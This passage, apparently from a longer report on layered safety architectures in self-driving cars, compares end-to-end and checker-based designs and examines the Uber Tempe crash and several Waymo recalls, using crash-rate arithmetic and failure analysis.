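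Accounts differ on how the car chooses between the learned model and the classical stack. Stellar Moments' *Jensen Huang’s CES 2026 Keynote* (2026), a summary of the chief executive's January talk, describes an evaluator that gives control to the model when confidence is high and to the stack when it is low. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" as a separate part of the system.

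Ralf Herrtwich, who directs automotive software at NVIDIA in Germany, described a filter instead in an interview with the trade newsletter DVN (2026). He said the classical stack checks whether each of the learned model's trajectories is safe, including ones the stack would never have planned itself. The car could use both methods, but only the filter could catch a mistake the model made with high confidence.

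Herrtwich estimated that the filter refuses about 2% of trajectories and expected this to fall to 0.2%. If the model proposes ten trajectories a second, a 2% rate would mean one refusal every five seconds on average. As with any checker, a falling refusal rate wouldn't by itself be evidence that the model was driving better. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the refused trajectories were dangerous.

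*Level 4 self-driving cars may come to Europe next year* (Davies, 2026) reports that keeping the learned model separate from the safety stack helps NVIDIA sell in many countries, because it can use the same model everywhere and adapt the safety stack's rules to each country. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, acknowledged that the fallback of stopping the car can be a problem on a narrow country road with nowhere to pull over, where the car may block the lane and another car could hit it.

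The system in the CLA is level 2, which means the driver has to supervise it at all times. Its crash record will therefore also depend on how well drivers pay attention. The system went on sale first in China and North America, and La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that Mercedes plans to introduce it in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026.

### The dispute over end-to-end driving

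Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not "meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He added that a car, unlike a chatbot, can't be refreshed after a mistake. Huang has a similar concern about NVIDIA's own learned model, Alpamayo. He says in Hawkins's *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* that NVIDIA is keeping its classical stack because "we don't know what [Alpamayo] can't do".

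Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi on the other side. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that the boundary between perceiving a scene and planning a response is hard to define, and that human judgements are hard to write as rules. He gave the example of a car that could either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A rule against entering that lane could block the better choice, and if the planner received only a list of objects, the list might leave out how deep the puddle looked.

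In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, makes a commercial argument for a single general driving model. Wayve wants to supply many carmakers and fleets, and building a separate network for each use would overload the company. A single model spreads the cost and adapts quickly to new vehicles. This is a good reason to share one driving model, but it doesn't rule out adding a separate checker. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, describes its system as end-to-end but also interpretable and verifiable.

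The two sides' designs overlap. Waymo also trains the parts of its driving model together, and those parts exchange learned representations as well as lists of objects, which partly answers Elluswamy's objection. Hawkins points out that several companies combine end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a separate component should be able to reject the learned model's proposals.

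The companies' records don't resolve this question because their injury figures aren't comparable. Hawkins reports that Tesla's Full Self-Driving had covered more than 8.5 billion miles and had been implicated in incidents involving 23 injuries and at least two deaths. That works out to 0.003 injuries per million miles, compared with Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes. But Tesla's drivers supervise the system and can prevent crashes. Tesla's 23 injuries also come only from known incidents in which the system was implicated, while Waymo's figure includes every reported injury crash, even when another driver was to blame.

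Companies other than Waymo publish little or no driverless mileage, and IIHS concludes that nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash. NVIDIA has tested its system against Tesla's, and an executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over about equally often. This is the most direct comparison between the two designs, but NVIDIA ran the test and Hawkins gives no figures. Drivers also take over in many situations that would not have led to a crash.

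### Why the records can't isolate the separate layer

To measure what a validation layer contributes, researchers would need to compare cars that have it with otherwise identical cars that don't. No company runs this comparison on public roads, and Waymo would have good ethical reasons not to.

The same low crash rate can result from a safe policy or from a checker that corrects an unsafe one. Suppose two companies each have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The first company's checker prevents 90% of the injury crashes its policy would otherwise cause, while the second company's checker prevents none. Removing the checkers would raise the first company's rate to 6.7 and leave the second's unchanged.

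Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't show whether a separate planning or checking layer improves safety, because the cars differ in too many other ways. Waymo's cars have lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on roads the company has already mapped. Tesla's rely on cameras and a supervising driver, and they operate over a much wider area. Waymo calls multiple types of sensor indispensable and describes its maps as a great help in poor visibility. Either the sensors or the maps could account for much of Waymo's advantage.

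Auto GCAS comes closest to isolating the effect of a separate layer, because the Air Force added it to existing aircraft with trained pilots. Investigators can also examine each save. For example, an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the system. The Air Force installed Auto GCAS on some F-16 models years before others, so researchers could compare the models' accident rates over the same period, although the models may fly different missions.

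Car companies could similarly record every trajectory that the checker refuses, then simulate what would have happened with and without the refusal. They could then estimate how many crashes refusals prevent and how many they cause, provided the simulated drivers react as real ones would. Waymo already has a simulator and millions of miles of new driving data each week, but its published crash figures give only the combined result.

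## Accident and recall reports: where layered systems failed

Accident investigations and recall reports sometimes show which part of a car failed, which crash totals don't. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and receives companies' recall reports. Neither agency sorts failures into the five places used here (specification, shared perception or model of the world, switch rule, fallback and people), so every placement below is an inference from the published facts.

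### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table is based on the software's record of the last seconds before the crash, published in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

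| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
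| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was walking steadily across the road.

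Uber capped the software's braking at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly it could build up, so braking took 1.4 s to reach the cap. The recorded speeds still imply that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 s before the impact, when it was roughly 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop. At 1.2 s before the impact, it was only about 22 m away, and no braking within Uber's limits could have prevented the collision.

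The software then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. During that second, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over, although the software didn't alert her. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. The concern was reasonable, since Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The count doesn't show how many followed needless braking.

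After the delay, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gently, which it did 0.2 s before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up still in place, the car would have reached her at more than 30 mph. If full braking at 7 m/s² had started immediately, the car would have reached her at about 20 mph.

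The Volvo also had a factory system that could brake for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. But Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

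The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 s before the impact, looked up about 1 s before it and began to steer 0.02 s before it. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor.

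The accident involved failures in at least four of the five places. The software's model of the world failed first, because it predicted the wrong path. The switch rule then delayed any response, the fallback was too weak to help, and the person who was supposed to compensate for these failures wasn't watching. Leaving out people who cross away from crosswalks could also count as a specification failure.

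After the crash, Uber changed each of these parts. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and could brake at the permitted maximum to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software was driving, brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Two ways to pass a school bus

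US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, reports emerged of Waymo's driverless taxis failing to do so. In the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to investigate, a Waymo taxi came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some of these violations happened. The car detected the bus and slowed or stopped. The software then calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of its way. The software already had this rule when Waymo changed how it predicted other road users' behavior in August 2025, and the new predictions triggered the rule at the wrong moment.

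This was probably a failure of the specification, which ranked keeping clear of a bus above waiting for it. Waymo's courtesy rule relied on predictions from the model of the world, so a change to that model made a previously harmless rule dangerous. A Simplex guarantee, by contrast, survives changes to the fast policy.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 to give priority to staying stopped for school buses. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

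On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed another stopped school bus, this time after a remote worker in Michigan gave it a wrong answer. The bus was picking up children, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus and another followed the Waymo car, but there was no crash.

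The switch rule seems to have worked, because the car sent a request for help when one was needed. The fallback also worked, since the car was waiting where the law required. The failure was probably in the last of the five places, the people involved. The NTSB has not explained why the worker gave the wrong answer. The worker may have assumed from the passing traffic that the signals were off, or may have been answering too many requests to look closely, like the coding-agent users with approval fatigue.

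### People as the slow layer

Driverless cars still rely on remote workers in difficult situations, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which began investigating the practice in February 2026 and questioned seven companies. These workers are a slow layer, like a planner that the software calls only when needed.

A remote worker can recognise things that the car's software can't, but the answer is valuable only if the car uses it well. In Austin, a single "No" was enough to set the car moving. Suppose the software is 95% sure that the signals are on, and workers give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is still

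0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 28%.

A wrong "No" is also much more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car towards a child rather than make a passenger wait a little longer. The car should therefore need stronger evidence to leave than to stay, such as a second worker's answer or its own observation that the stop arms have folded in. The NTSB's preliminary findings don't include the software's confidence, so this calculation only illustrates the risk of letting one answer overrule the car.

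It is unclear whether the November update added the question sent to the remote worker. Waymo mentions "other enhancements" around school buses in its recall report but doesn't describe them. If the question was one of them, the update replaced a software failure with a failure in the remote check.

### Did the school-bus update work?

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

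These incidents show that the update didn't end the problem, but they don't show that it was useless. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 10 buses a month for two months before the update and 3 a month for eight school months afterwards. Then 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

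Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and acts on it, and schools close for part of that period. The regulator has not yet found the update inadequate.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but injured nobody.

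Perception worked well enough here, and the failure was probably in the fallback. Slowing down helps with many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time and makes a collision less severe, but it protects much less against deep water, which can carry away a slow car too.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them from operating when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. This adds a safeguard above the driving software, roughly where a planner would be. But it doesn't correct how the cars respond to water, so a car could still make the same mistake if the weather controls miss a sudden flood. In May, NHTSA required Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy, which was still in development.

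### Closed freeway lanes

A third recall, of 3,871 cars, followed two groups of incidents on freeways. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

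Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons for such events. The software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, which is a perception failure. It also sometimes put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, which looks like a specification failure. In the school-bus recall, the software similarly ranked two reasonable rules in the wrong order. Testing each rule separately can miss this fault, because it appears only when the rules conflict.

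In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car may already be in one. It also improved how it identifies planned closures and let remote workers do more to help a car that has entered a zone. The last change makes the cars rely more on the kind of human check that failed in Austin.

Five of the Phoenix incidents happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. The cars ran the same software, so they were likely to make the same mistake in similar conditions. A fallback can also fail across a whole fleet. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions an April malfunction that left more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China. That many stopped cars can block roads that other drivers and ambulances need, even though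 a single stopped car is often harmless.

### Mechanisms without rates

These reports are most useful for finding out how a failure happened. The recall report on the autumn school-bus violations shows that the cars had detected the buses, though a roadside observer could have thought they hadn't. Better cameras would therefore not have solved the problem.

The reports can't show how often such failures happen. Waymo knew of 12 citations, but its recall report doesn't say how many times its cars encountered a stopped school bus. All three recall forms put the "estimated percentage with defect" at 100%, which means every recalled car had the faulty software or settings, not that every car would fail each time.

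Recall reports also leave out successes, because there is usually nothing to report when a remote worker correctly tells a car to keep waiting or a checker blocks a dangerous manoeuvre. Four failures of layered systems are therefore not enough to judge whether the layers prevent thousands of accidents or almost none.

How much a report explains depends partly on who wrote it. The NTSB obtained Uber's recorded data and could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second. Waymo wrote its own recall reports, which describe each defect in a few sentences and leave the cause field blank.

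None of the three mentions Waymo's onboard validation layer, which is supposed to check trajectories against traffic laws. In the school-bus cases, the layer may have used the same wrong predictions as the rest of the software, in which case it would need more independent ones. Its rules may have contained the same wrong priority and would then need correcting. Or it may have flagged the trajectory but been unable to stop the car, in which case it would need the authority to do so.

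The NTSB's final report on Austin may explain more, including why the remote worker answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the report to take 12 to 24 months.
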